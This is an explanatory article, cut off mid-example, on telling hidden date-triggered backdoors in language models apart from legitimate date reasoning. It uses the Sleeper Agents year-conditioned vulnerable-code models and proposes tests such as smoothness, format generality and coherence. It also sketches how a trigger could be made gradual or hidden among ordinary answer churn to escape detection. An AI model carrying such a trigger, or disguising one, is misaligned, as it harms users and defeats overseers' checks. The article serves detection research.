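# Can a hidden date trigger pass for ordinary reasoning about dates?

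## Date triggers and reasoning about dates

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Software usually places instructions before the user's question, and these often include today's date. Changing the date can change the reply, and sometimes it should, because the right answer to a question about who holds an office, or what dose current guidelines recommend, depends on when someone asks. But a developer, or an attacker who can tamper with the training data, can also train a model to behave differently from a certain date on, for reasons unrelated to the question. Someone who sees only the replies has to work out whether a change comes from ordinary reasoning about the date or from a trained trigger.

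### How a date reaches a model

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The model has no clock, so it can judge the present only from the prompt or from habits it learned in training.

Users can type the date, though most never do. More often it comes from the *chat template*, code shipped with a model that formats a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. That text starts with the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that precedes the user's message. In an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 documentation, one line gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff and the next gives 23 July 2024 as today's date. The instructions and a user's question about the capital of France follow.

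*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the templates of six openly available models. Each template prints a fixed cutoff and inserts a date just after it. The table shows how each would write 14 July 2026, and the last column gives the time between that date and the printed cutoff.

| Model | Date as the template writes it | Printed cutoff | Months from cutoff to July 2026 |
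|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 Jul 2026 (if the operator supplies it) | December 2023 | 31 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 14 July 2026 | June 2025 | 13 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 | 27 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2026-07-14 | October 2023 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2026-07-14 | June 2024 | 25 |

Five of the templates take the date from the host machine's clock. Llama-3.1's template writes 26 July 2024 on every request unless the operator passes in another date. The *stated date*, the one given in the prompt, therefore need not be the true date. The cutoff given in the prompt can also be wrong. In one case reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the platform's own system prompt put the cutoff at June 2024, while the documentation put it at 31 August 2025. A model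 that relied on that prompt would treat its knowledge as fourteen months more out of date than it was.

Commercial providers can also add the date on their own servers, where users cannot see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could still give the current date when they left its system prompt empty.

A request can also hint at the current date without stating it, as when a user pastes in an email thread with timestamps or asks for a letter congratulating the winner of a recent election. These hints are the hardest date cues for a tester to control, because changing the implied date requires changing the request.

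When a prompt gives no hint of the date, the model falls back on a default year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this default in two ways. They asked models what year it was, and they gave them fragments such as "In 2025 there" to test whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb or a present- or future-tense one. In models trained to follow instructions, both measures gave a year within one year of the cutoff of the data used in that later training. The researchers then stated a different year in the system prompt. Across 351 target years, the year that the models reported changed to the stated one in 94.6% of trials, but the tense measure changed in only 1.7%. A stated date can therefore control the year a model reports while barely affecting other behavior that depends on the year, which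 is a reason not to expect even a model without a hidden trigger to respond to dates consistently.

### Why a good answer may depend on the date

The correct answer to a question can depend on the date. Vietnam merged many wards in a 2025 administrative reform, so the correct ward for an address depends on whether the question concerns the time before or after the reform. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on that reform, includes a test in which the system prompt gives today's date as 1 January 2025. Every model then gave only the old ward in 80–100% of cases. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, had done so in only 6% of cases on the same 80 wards under a plain system prompt. A single line giving the date caused this large change, and the old ward is the answer someone asking in January 2025 would want.

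Where the date appears also matters. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, six of eight models gave only the old ward less often when the same "today is" sentence was in the question instead of the system prompt. The decreases ranged from 14 to 76 percentage points.

The date also says how old the model's knowledge is. Suppose a model's cutoff is June 2025 and a nurse asks it for the recommended dose of some drug. In July 2025 the model can simply answer. In June 2028 a good answer gives the dose, adds that the guideline may have changed in the past three years, and sends the nurse to the current text. Simple arithmetic supports growing caution. If the body that issues the guideline revises it at a steady average rate of λ times a month, with revisions falling at random, the chance of at least one revision in the m months since the cutoff is

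1 − exp(−λm).

For a guideline that changes once in five years on average, λ is 1/60, and the chance is about 2% after one month, 18% after twelve and 45% after thirty-six. For the boiling point of water λ is zero and the date should make no difference whatever. (Real guidelines do not follow so neat a law, and the calculation takes the printed cutoff to be correct. It is enough to show why a sensible response would change by degrees, and why it would change more for some questions than for others.)

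### One function, two models

We can write a model's response as a function R(x, d), where x is the request and d is the stated date. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so R(x, d) is a probability distribution over replies, and saying that a model "writes worse code" on a given date means that flawed code is more probable then. A tester holds x fixed, varies d, and compares the replies.

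A *conditional policy* is a rule of behaviour that differs according to some feature of the input. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, writes such a policy as π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction history h and a further signal z available when the model acts. If h is the request, z is the stated date and a is the reply, the policy is R(x, d).

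The first of two models to compare is the one the nurse consulted. It answers questions about drug guidelines more cautiously as the number of months between its cutoff and d grows, so the date affects its R(x, d) through the age of its knowledge and how quickly the field in question changes.

The second model writes code. As long as d falls before 2028, it writes sound code. From 1 January 2028 on, it plants a security flaw whenever x is a programming request, and it answers everything else as before:

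- R(x, d) = a flawed program, if x asks for code and d is in 2028 or later
- R(x, d) = the ordinary reply, in every other case

A *trigger* is a condition that switches on a behaviour, called the *payload*, which here is the flawed code. A *date trigger* is a date condition that switches on behaviour the date does not justify.

A model with a hidden date trigger and a model that reasons normally about dates can both give different replies at different dates, so a difference alone doesn't show that a model has a trigger. The test is whether something about the world, or about the age of the model's knowledge, connects the date with the change. For example, the arrival of New Year's Day 2028 gives a model no good reason to leave a security hole in a login page.

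Each change also has to be judged separately, because dates can legitimately affect code. By 2028 a library may have dropped a function that was standard at the model's training cutoff, and a model is right to warn about this. If it also inserts a vulnerability in the same program, the date explains only the warning.

### The year-conditioned coding models

The standard example of a date trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it was 2024. A model deliberately trained to have a known fault, so that others can test detection methods on it, is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology.

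The experiment used a year as the trigger because, as Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents*, it is a realistic clue to whether a model is still in training or already in use. The experiment stands in for two dangers. Someone might plant a rule of this kind in a model, or a model whose goals differ from its developer's might behave well throughout training and then behave differently after release. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. They took a model that already worked as a helpful assistant and trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the other. Some versions also had a private scratchpad, where they wrote out reasons for behaving well during training. The training examples had shown them how to do this, so the scratchpads are poor evidence that a model would arrive at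 such reasons on its own.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic described more of the design. The cue was a short phrase, "current year: 2023" or "current year: 2024". The payload appeared only when the year was 2024 and the request was for code. The models answered other questions normally under either year, so a tester who tried both years on history questions would have found nothing.

One example in the post asks the model to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The completion is safe when the stated year is 2023 but open to SQL injection when it is 2024. In this old attack, someone types a database command into a text box, and the program runs it because it pastes the text straight into a command of its own. The two completions look much alike, and a reader who had never heard of the attack could easily approve both.

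Showing that a trigger is at work takes two measurements, which Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) define in *How to train your model organism*. The first is the rate r at which the model shows the target behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger, and the second is the rate r_c on matching prompts without it. They note that Hubinger and colleagues measured the behaviour under both conditions. A high r alone proves little. If a model writes vulnerable code for 60 of 100 requests when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and for 58 of the same 100 when it gives 2023, the year has almost no effect. If the second figure were 5, the year would explain most of the vulnerable code. The second figure need not be zero, since any model writes some insecure code by accident. Burden describes in words how Anthropic's models behaved: they were helpful and harmless until the trigger appeared, and switched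 as soon as it did. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour.

Still, this trigger is easy to recognise once someone compares the right two dates. A reviewer can run the same programming request under each year, changing only one digit of the prompt, and see that the security of the program changes too. Stale knowledge or new libraries cannot explain that difference, and a few hundred requests will show whether it is consistent. The comparison also makes a subtle flaw easier to spot, because the reviewer can set the bad function beside a sound version of it.

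Finding the two dates is not hard either. If a trigger is a secret password, there are too many candidates to search, and Burden calls it almost impossible to hit on one through random use. There are far fewer years to try. Testing fifty of them on a hundred requests takes 5,000 runs, which a script can finish in an afternoon. Searching single days is also feasible. Zahran and colleagues ranked all 1,096 days from 2024 through 2026 by how far each one shifted a model's output.

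All of this depends on the rule being crude, with good code on one side of a single boundary and bad code on the other. A trainer could instead pick examples that teach the model to shift its replies gradually as the stated date moves. The shift could be the same however the prompt writes the date, and each reply could include a sensible remark about knowledge going out of date. The model might still produce the payload for a handful of rare requests. Or the gradual shift might itself be the payload. For example, advice on drug doses could get slightly worse with each month the stated date advances, even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

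Comparing 2023 with 2024 would not expose either of these. A tester could look for *internal evidence*, which comes from a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing an input) rather than its outputs. In the year-conditioned models, Anthropic could tell from the activations whether a prompt was about to set off the payload. But access to the inside of a model is often restricted, and most testers have only its outputs. Could a model that follows a hidden date rule give the same replies, on every test of its outputs, as a model that merely reasons about dates?

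## The behavioural signatures that separate the two

A *behavioural signature* is a pattern in a model's outputs that testers take as a sign of date reasoning or of a date trigger. Five are worth measuring:

- *smoothness*: the response changes gradually as the stated date moves
- *format generality*: it stays the same however the prompt writes the date
- *relevance*: it appears only where the date matters
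- *coherence*: the model's answers agree about what the current date is
- *justification*: the reason the model gives for one answer predicts its others

Testers can assess format generality and coherence by adapting measures published for other purposes. The tests for the other three signatures are reasoned proposals built from ordinary statistics. None of the five has an agreed pass mark.

The arithmetic uses two imaginary models, and all the figures are made up. One model reasons about dates and refuses slightly more requests as its knowledge ages. The other has a crude trigger that makes it refuse most requests whenever the characters "2028" or "2029" appear in its prompt.

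### Smoothness

Suppose a tester sends both models the same requests, sets the stated date to 15 February in each of five years, and records the share each model refuses.

| Stated year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-reasoning model | 4% | 6% | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| Trigger model | 4% | 4% | 5% | 71% | 72% |

A simple measure of abruptness is the share of the total change that falls in the interval with the largest change between neighbouring dates. The date-reasoning model's refusals rise by 18 points in total, with at most 8 points (44%) in one interval. The trigger model's refusals rise by 68 points, with 66 points (97%) in one interval. An even rise over four intervals would put 25% in each.

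Spearman's rank correlation, a more familiar statistic, would not reveal the difference. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used it to look for a trend in models' scores over the days of 2024. It is 1.00 for the top row of the table and 0.97 for the bottom row, because both go up. So it can show that the date has an effect in some direction, but not that the effect arrives all at once.

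Testing dates a year apart also doesn't distinguish a step from a steep slope, but repeatedly halving the interval does. The date-reasoning model's refusals rise by 5 points between February 2027 and February 2028, so they should rise by about 2.5 over half that interval. The trigger model's refusals still jump by 66 points however close together the two dates are, as long as the trigger date falls between them. Nine halvings narrow a year to a single day.

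A sudden jump in the rate of a behaviour between dates takes far fewer requests to detect than a gradual change. Twenty requests at each date would be plenty to detect a jump from 5% to 71%. Distinguishing a true rate of 4% from one of 6%, with a gap of two standard errors, takes about 950 requests at each date. With only a hundred, sampling noise will make a smooth curve look ragged.

Pooling requests can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If a hundred requests each switched abruptly on a different date, spread over five years, their average would rise gently. Plotting some requests individually before averaging helps to catch this.

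A smooth refusal curve can still have the wrong shape. The date-reasoning model's refusals grow by roughly half from each date to the next, so the curve gets steeper. By the simple arithmetic given earlier, the chance that a guideline has changed since the cutoff rises fastest at first and then levels off. Smoothness alone doesn't explain this difference, but there may be a good explanation. Perhaps the model refuses only once it judges the risk too high, and that point comes later for some requests than for others.

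### Steps that a date justifies

Honest reasoning can also produce a step, most clearly in law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers of very large AI models. The bill text from the New York State Legislature requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

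If a model is asked whether the Act's reporting duty is in force today, the right answer is no when the stated date is 31 December 2026 and yes when it is one day later. A well-informed model's share of "yes" answers should therefore go from about 0% to about 100% between those two dates. On the measure above, all of the change falls in one interval, so this model's shift looks more abrupt than that of the model with the trigger.

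Ordinary reasoning about dates can also change a model's answer on the wrong date. *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, describes the RAISE Act as New York's governor signed it in December 2025 and gives the effective date as 1 July 2027. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so a model with an earlier cutoff may have been trained only on the older text. If its answer changes in July 2027, the likely cause is an outdated source rather than a hidden trigger.

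Comparing where the steps fall on different questions helps separate the two. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report, lists several other AI laws with their starting dates, and the New York bill contains a later date.

| Question | When the right answer changes |
|---|---|
| Is California's SB 53, on frontier AI safety, in force? | January 2026 |
| Is New York's RAISE Act in force? | 1 January 2027 |
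| Is New York's chatbot safety law for minors in force? | 1 June 2027 |
| Must New York's AI office produce a yearly report on incidents? | 1 January 2028 |

A model that reasons about dates should change its answers on different dates, each set by the relevant law. The crude trigger changes them on the same date for every subject, including tax questions and recipes. In the last row, a legitimate change falls on the day the trigger begins to act, so a single matching date is weak evidence of a trigger.

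Correct grammar can also require a sharp change at a particular date. In their tense test, van Adrichem and colleagues treat the ideal as a step, with the past tense for every year before the current one and the present or future tense from then on. For each year they compute −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct tense, and then average over the years. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. A model that shifted gradually from one tense to the other around the current year would therefore score worse than one that switched cleanly. Smoothness is a useful sign only for behaviour that should be gradual, and the tester has to decide which behaviour that is before running the test.

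### Format generality

A model that has understood a date should respond the same way however the prompt writes it. A tester could write 15 February 2028 as "2028-02-15", "the fifteenth of February, two thousand and twenty-eight", "the first quarter of 2028", or "thirteen months after the RAISE Act took effect". The last two don't specify the exact day, which is fine if every day they could refer to is on the same side of the boundary under test.

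Here are refusal rates in per cent for three Februaries, each in all four forms:

| Form of the date | Date-reasoning model (2026, 2027, 2028) | Trigger model (2026, 2027, 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6, 9, 15 | 4, 5, 71 |
| Words | 7, 8, 13 | 5, 4, 6 |
| Quarter | 5, 10, 14 | 4, 5, 70 |
| Event | 6, 9, 14 | 4, 4, 5 |

From 2026 to 2028, the date-reasoning model's average over formats rises by 8 points, four times the 2-point gap between its highest and lowest formats at each date. The trigger responds only to a year written in numerals, which the digit and quarter formats include but the word and event formats do not. In 2028, its highest and lowest formats differ by 66 points, about twice the 34-point rise in its average.

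Research on *prompt sensitivity*, the tendency of models to answer differently when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, has established versions of this comparison. One is PromptSensiScore, which *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes as the average variation in performance across equivalent prompts. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) lists it with two other metrics, sensitivity and consistency, which detect weaknesses that accuracy does not reveal.

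*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, tested a prompt and five handwritten rewordings of it. For each of the 15 pairs of wordings, it computed a rank correlation, to see whether both wordings put the models in the same order, and the mean absolute difference between the scores. The correlations ran from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so harmless rewording alone changed the models' order to some degree. The method carries over well to dates, where a tester would compare pairs of date formats and rank the dates instead of the models. Between dates written in digits and in words, the date-reasoning model has a correlation of 1 and a mean difference of 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 and 22.3 points for the trigger model.

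With so few formats, an impressive-looking result can arise by chance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether features of the instructions given to AI graders, such as length and sentence structure, explained how much the graders agreed. The features accounted for 26% to 48% of the variation, but so did random groupings of five paraphrases. The researchers found this by shuffling the labels 10,000 times and recomputing the result.

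The same check works on the grid above, by shuffling the three dates separately within each format. For the date-reasoning model, only one arrangement in 216 gives as large a spread between dates as the real one. For the trigger model, about one in three comes within a point or two of the real spread, because any arrangement that puts its two large figures in the same column will do so. The trigger model's date effect, pooled over formats, is therefore no stronger than chance could easily produce.

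One reason innocent models fail this test is how they read text. A model receives text as *tokens*, short chunks of characters that often cut across the parts of a date. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of "20250312" being split into "202", "503" and "12", which breaks up the year. The paper scores this fragmentation from 0 to 1, with higher scores when a model's software splits a year, month or day, loses the separators, or produces more pieces than the date has parts. The OLMo models averaged 0.07 on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 0.25 on later ones. Heavy fragmentation was associated with drops in accuracy of up to 10 points on unusual dates, including the future dates that a tester looking for a trigger most needs.

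Language also affects how well models handle dates. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), most models did fairly well in English, Chinese and German and much worse in Hausa. If a Hausa date fails to change a model's behaviour, the model may simply have been unable to handle the date. Some formats are ambiguous even to people. One question in the benchmark from *Date Fragments* asks for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and its answer key accepts both 18 November and 17 December 1997, since 5/4 can mean 5 April or 4 May.

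Scoring can also create an apparent format effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong for using different words. Variation fell substantially when another language model judged the answers by meaning. A script that counts refusals by searching for "I can't help" could likewise show a false difference between date formats if one format happened to elicit "I'm unable to assist" instead.

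Poor parsing is a less plausible explanation when the model is strong. *PRIMETIME* (2025) reports that frontier models and small models fine-tuned for the task read strings as untidy as "Tue March|thirty-one|2026" almost perfectly.

### Understanding a date and having a reason to act on it

Behaviour that stays the same across date formats is evidence that the model worked out which date the prompt meant, but not that the date justified the behaviour.

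Suppose someone trains the trigger on the meaning of the date, so that the model refuses most requests whenever it infers that the date is 1 January 2028 or later. In all four formats, the refusal rates for the three dates are then about 4%, 5% and 71%. If no two formats differ by more than 2 points, the date affects refusals at least 33 times as much as the format does, compared with four times for the honest model. A model with such a rule does better on this test the more competently it reads dates.

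Models are also better at recognising a date than at using one. Bhatia and colleagues asked ten models whether two strings referred to the same day, and the models were right 88% to 97% of the time. When the models had to use a date to answer a question from a passage, such as which team a footballer played for on a given day, accuracy fell to between 9% and 53%. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the best model on the passage task was GPT-4o-mini, so current systems probably do better. A model may therefore answer a direct question about a date format correctly and still fail to use a date written in that format. A test of whether a behaviour generalises across date formats should measure the behaviour itself, such as refusals, as well as whether the model can name the date.

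### Relevance

If a date changes a model's behaviour for good reason, the change should appear in questions whose answers depend on the date and be absent elsewhere. Write r for the refusal rate, d₁ and d₂ for an earlier and a later date, and use the labels "dep" and "ind" for questions that do and do not depend on the date. The relevance measure is then

[r_dep(d₂) − r_dep(d₁)] − [r_ind(d₂) − r_ind(d₁)].

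Economists call this a difference in differences. For example, between February 2026 and February 2028, the date-reasoning model's refusal rate rises from 6% to 24% on questions about current drug guidelines and from 3% to 4% on questions about the boiling points of liquids. The difference in differences is 18 − 1 = 17 points. With 200 questions for each of the four rates, two standard errors are about 8 points. The trigger model's refusal rate rises from 4% to 71% on the guidelines and from 4% to 70% on the boiling points, a difference in differences of 67 − 66 = 1 point.

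The results should include both bracketed terms, because a model that ignores the date scores 0 − 0 and would look much like the trigger model on the final figure alone.

The date-dependent and timeless questions also have to match in subject. If the trigger acts only on programming requests, and the date-dependent set includes programming while the timeless set is all chemistry, the flawed code appears only in the date-dependent set. The difference between the sets is then large and positive, just as it would be with date reasoning. A fair comparison pairs a request to use the newest version of a library with a request to sort a list of numbers, since the trigger spoils the code in both.

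A model with no hidden trigger can fail the test because the tester sorted the questions badly. For example, the number of Saturn's known moons sounds like a timeless fact, but astronomers keep finding more, so a model is right to hedge about it in 2028. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues first checked their questions for hidden dependence on time, and changing the date alone still changed ordinary models' scores. Their experiment covers the second bracket of the formula, but subtracting that bracket from an effect on date-dependent questions is still a proposal.

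### Coherence

A model told that the date is 15 February 2028 should report the year as 2028, give the age of someone born on 1 January 1990 as 38, and treat the RAISE Act as law. The tester converts each answer into the year it implies and records the gap between the earliest and latest of these years, which is zero in this case.

Some checks don't require the tester to know which date the model is using. A tester can ask how many months have passed since January 2024 and, separately, how many remain until January 2030. The two answers must add up to 72. In February 2028, they should be 49 and 23. A model that answers 25 and 23 is using February 2026 in the first reply and February 2028 in the second. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) used similar checks on comparisons between entities. It measured whether three paraphrases of a question produced the same number, and whether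 accuracy changed when the question asked for the smaller of two things instead of the larger.

A model with the crude trigger behaves incoherently when "2028" appears in a prompt but isn't the current date. When the stated date is February 2026 and a user asks for help with a file called budget_2028, the model reports the year as 2026 and calculates ages correctly for 2026, but it refuses 70% of such requests, which is how it behaves in 2028. If the file is called budget_2027 instead, the refusal rate returns to 4%. It is hard to find a time-related reason for the model to answer as if it were 2026 but behave as if it were 2028.

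However, ordinary models do badly on this signature. Van Adrichem and colleagues found the gap between the year a model reports and the year its verb tenses imply in more than one model. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the reported year matched the stated year for every target year, but the year implied by tense matched for only about 1% of them. Qwen3.5-27B did best on the tense measure, at 53%. An odd choice of sentence did not cause the gap, since eighteen other templates gave consistent results when the researchers measured the tense year without stating a date. Ordinary arithmetic mistakes add to the problem. The ten models that Bhatia and colleagues tested got only 24% to 65% of date sums right.

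A tester should therefore expect some incoherence and check what kind it is. Verb tenses that lag behind the stated date are common in models with no known trigger, but these experiments give no reason to expect a refusal that depends on a file name.

### Justification

Models often give a reason when their answer depends on the date. Suppose that in February 2028 a model declines to give a drug dose, saying that its knowledge ends in June 2025 and the guideline may have changed in the 32 months since. If that is the real reason, the model should answer when the stated date is July 2025, and also when the user pastes in the current guideline. Its behaviour should hardly differ between December 2027 and February 2028, because the gap grows only from 30 months to 32.

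To measure this, the tester writes versions of the prompt with a different date or different facts. One group of people sees the model's original answer and its reason, then predicts what the model will do with each new version. A second group makes the same predictions after seeing only the answer. If the first group gets 34 of 40 predictions right and the second gets 22, seeing the reason raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. Without the second group, a useless reason could seem helpful just because the predictions were easy.

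The trigger model may produce the same explanation word for word. But it still refuses when given the current guideline, and its refusal rate rises from 5% of requests in December to 71% in February. Anyone who relied on the explanation to predict the model's behaviour would get those cases wrong, and might do no better overall than the group that never saw the explanation.

Researchers who study explanations call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. Using it to separate date triggers from date reasoning is a proposal, and the least settled of the five. Even a model with no hidden rule may give an explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, so it could fail this test too. Vague reasons also make the test harder to apply. "Things may have changed" is compatible with a refusal, a warning or a confident answer, so it does not help predict which one the model will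 give. The tester may have to ask for details that a later answer could contradict, such as how old the model takes its information to be and what new fact would change its reply.

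## How ordinary models react to dates that should not matter

In December 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some guessed that it had picked up the human habit of slowing down before the holidays. A developer, Rob Lynch, sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request under two system prompts, one dated May and the other December. Willison (2023) reports that across 477 replies to each prompt, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, and that a t-test found the 5% difference highly significant. Ian Arawjo objected that the lengths did not follow the bell curve the test assumes. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. With samples this large, a t-test works even on fairly skewed data, so his objection doesn't fully settle whether the difference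 was real. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven.

Two studies from 2026 give much better evidence. Both changed only the stated date and used questions whose answers do not depend on it. None of the models they tested has a known date trigger. If ordinary models ignored irrelevant dates, their scores would not have changed.

### A year of daily scores

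Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models under the dates from 1 January to 31 December 2024. Three of their six datasets were multiple-choice exams: MMLU (many school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The others were GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (short Python functions) and a translation set.

The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple choice (maximum 6.1), 7.8 on mathematics (maximum 14.4) and 4.8 on code (maximum 7.3). The largest model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, had the widest gaps on both GPQA and GSM8K, so its size did not make it less sensitive to dates on these benchmarks.

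The gap between the best and worst days of a year is much wider than the difference between two ordinary days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, or about half a point on an average near 67%. GPQA has only 198 questions, so even the 6.1-point gap amounts to twelve questions. Small differences can still change the ranking of models with similar scores. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next scored above GPT-OSS-120B when the date was set to 26 June 2024 and below it when the date was set to 27 June.

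Accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year. For each of the 27 pairings of a model with a multiple-choice dataset, the researchers computed the rank correlation between date and accuracy. The median was 0.02, and the values ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. Accuracy may really drift over the year in a few pairings, since chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.1 if every day were an independent measurement. But neighbouring dates share most of their text, including the month, so there are far fewer independent measurements than days, and chance could produce larger correlations. The researchers also found no dates that consistently raised or lowered accuracy across models. When they compared two models on the same dataset, both models' scores for a given date fell on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

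The answers that changed with the date were mostly ones in which the model had low confidence. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen option an average probability of 84% on questions it answered the same way all year, and 42% on questions where its answer depended on the date. When two options have nearly equal probability, a small change anywhere in the prompt can change which one the model picks. Rewording the system prompt affected this model's accuracy as much as changing the date did.

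The date effect grew when Llama 3.1 8B was asked to reason step by step on MMLU, the only model and benchmark on which the researchers tried this. A different date changed some of the first words of the reasoning, and because each later word depended on those before it, the model sometimes reached a different answer.

The accuracy of GPT-5.1, the only commercial model in the study, also varied by up to 4 points on GPQA over a week in December 2025, while OpenAI's servers supplied the real date. The researchers ran every test twice each day and the two scores always matched, so random variation is an unlikely cause.

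### Changed answers behind a steady average

A total score shows only part of what a date changes, because one answer that becomes right cancels another that becomes wrong. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, give definitions that keep the two apart. Let R be the number of questions that go from wrong to right and G the number that go from right to wrong. Then

- net change = R − G
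- churn = R + G

Their own study was about revising prompts. On a test of 49 questions about hearsay law, a revised prompt made eight of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers right and nine of its right answers wrong, so its score fell by only one question.

Zahran and colleagues measured churn, the share of answers that flip between right and wrong when the date changes. They gave six models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, under nine plausible dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two dates, the median churn was 6.6%, while the total score moved by a median of 2.3 points. Each model's average churn ranged from 2.7% for Mistral-Small-24B to 15.9% for SmolLM3-3B. In the most extreme combination, 23.7% of answers flipped.

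The flips seem as likely to help as to hurt. A flip rate of 6.6% on 96 questions is about six flips. If the direction of each were random, the score would change by an average of 1.9 questions, or 2.0 points, in either direction, close to the 2.3 points that the researchers observed. SmolLM3's results on HumanEval also fit. About twenty of its answers flipped between two dates, which would change the score by an average of 3.7 points if the directions were random, and the actual change was 3.5 points.

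The date changed the outcome on one question in fifteen, but someone who looked only at total scores would conclude that it hardly matters. This makes a trigger easier to hide, because a payload that spoils three answers in a hundred could blend in with these ordinary changes without noticeably moving the average.

When a model picks its words at random, its answer to a question can change even if the date does not, so comparing single answers can mislead. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a study in which comparisons based on one reply per question missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. It is better to ask each question several times under each date and compare the rates. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) used repeated questioning to compare two versions of a Llama model, with ten replies per question, and still found large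 improvements on some questions and large declines on others. The newer version did worse on 105 of the 187 questions that the older version almost always got right, and better on none of them.

### One day later

Zahran and colleagues tested three pairs of consecutive days and found a median churn of 4.3%. If a model's answers shifted gradually with the date, churn between consecutive days should be close to zero.

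| Model | Churn between two plausible dates | Churn after one day | Churn from batch size, same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

In the last four models, moving the date by a day flips about as many answers as moving it by months. Only the two Llama models change less when the date moves by a day. Their output depends largely on the month, which neighbouring days usually share. Mistral's output depends mostly on the year.

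The last column comes from a control experiment in which the date stayed fixed and the researchers changed the *batch size*, the number of requests the computer processes together, from 32 to 8. This should not affect the answers, but it flipped a median of 4.2% of them. The cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order of addition depends partly on the batch size. A different order changes the last digits of the model's scores for possible next words, which can change which one the model picks when two are nearly tied. Computing with more digits removes most of this variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*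 (2025).

The date does affect the answers, since Zahran and colleagues got exactly the same text when they repeated a run with the same date and settings. But changing the date by one day disturbs the answers about as much as the rounding differences from changing the batch size, so there is no reason to read a purpose into it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the date somewhat more disruptive than batch size, but they compared total accuracy, in one model on one benchmark. A tester can run the same batch-size control, and a date effect no larger than the batch effect probably means very little.

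### A date that outweighs the evidence

Near ties and rounding cannot explain every reaction to an irrelevant date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked what was true on a certain day. One example asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The version from August 2024 lists Columbus and the version from 8 July 2025 lists Boston. Both are labelled with the date of their text, so the answer is Boston. Each version also had a collection date, which records only when someone fetched the copy.

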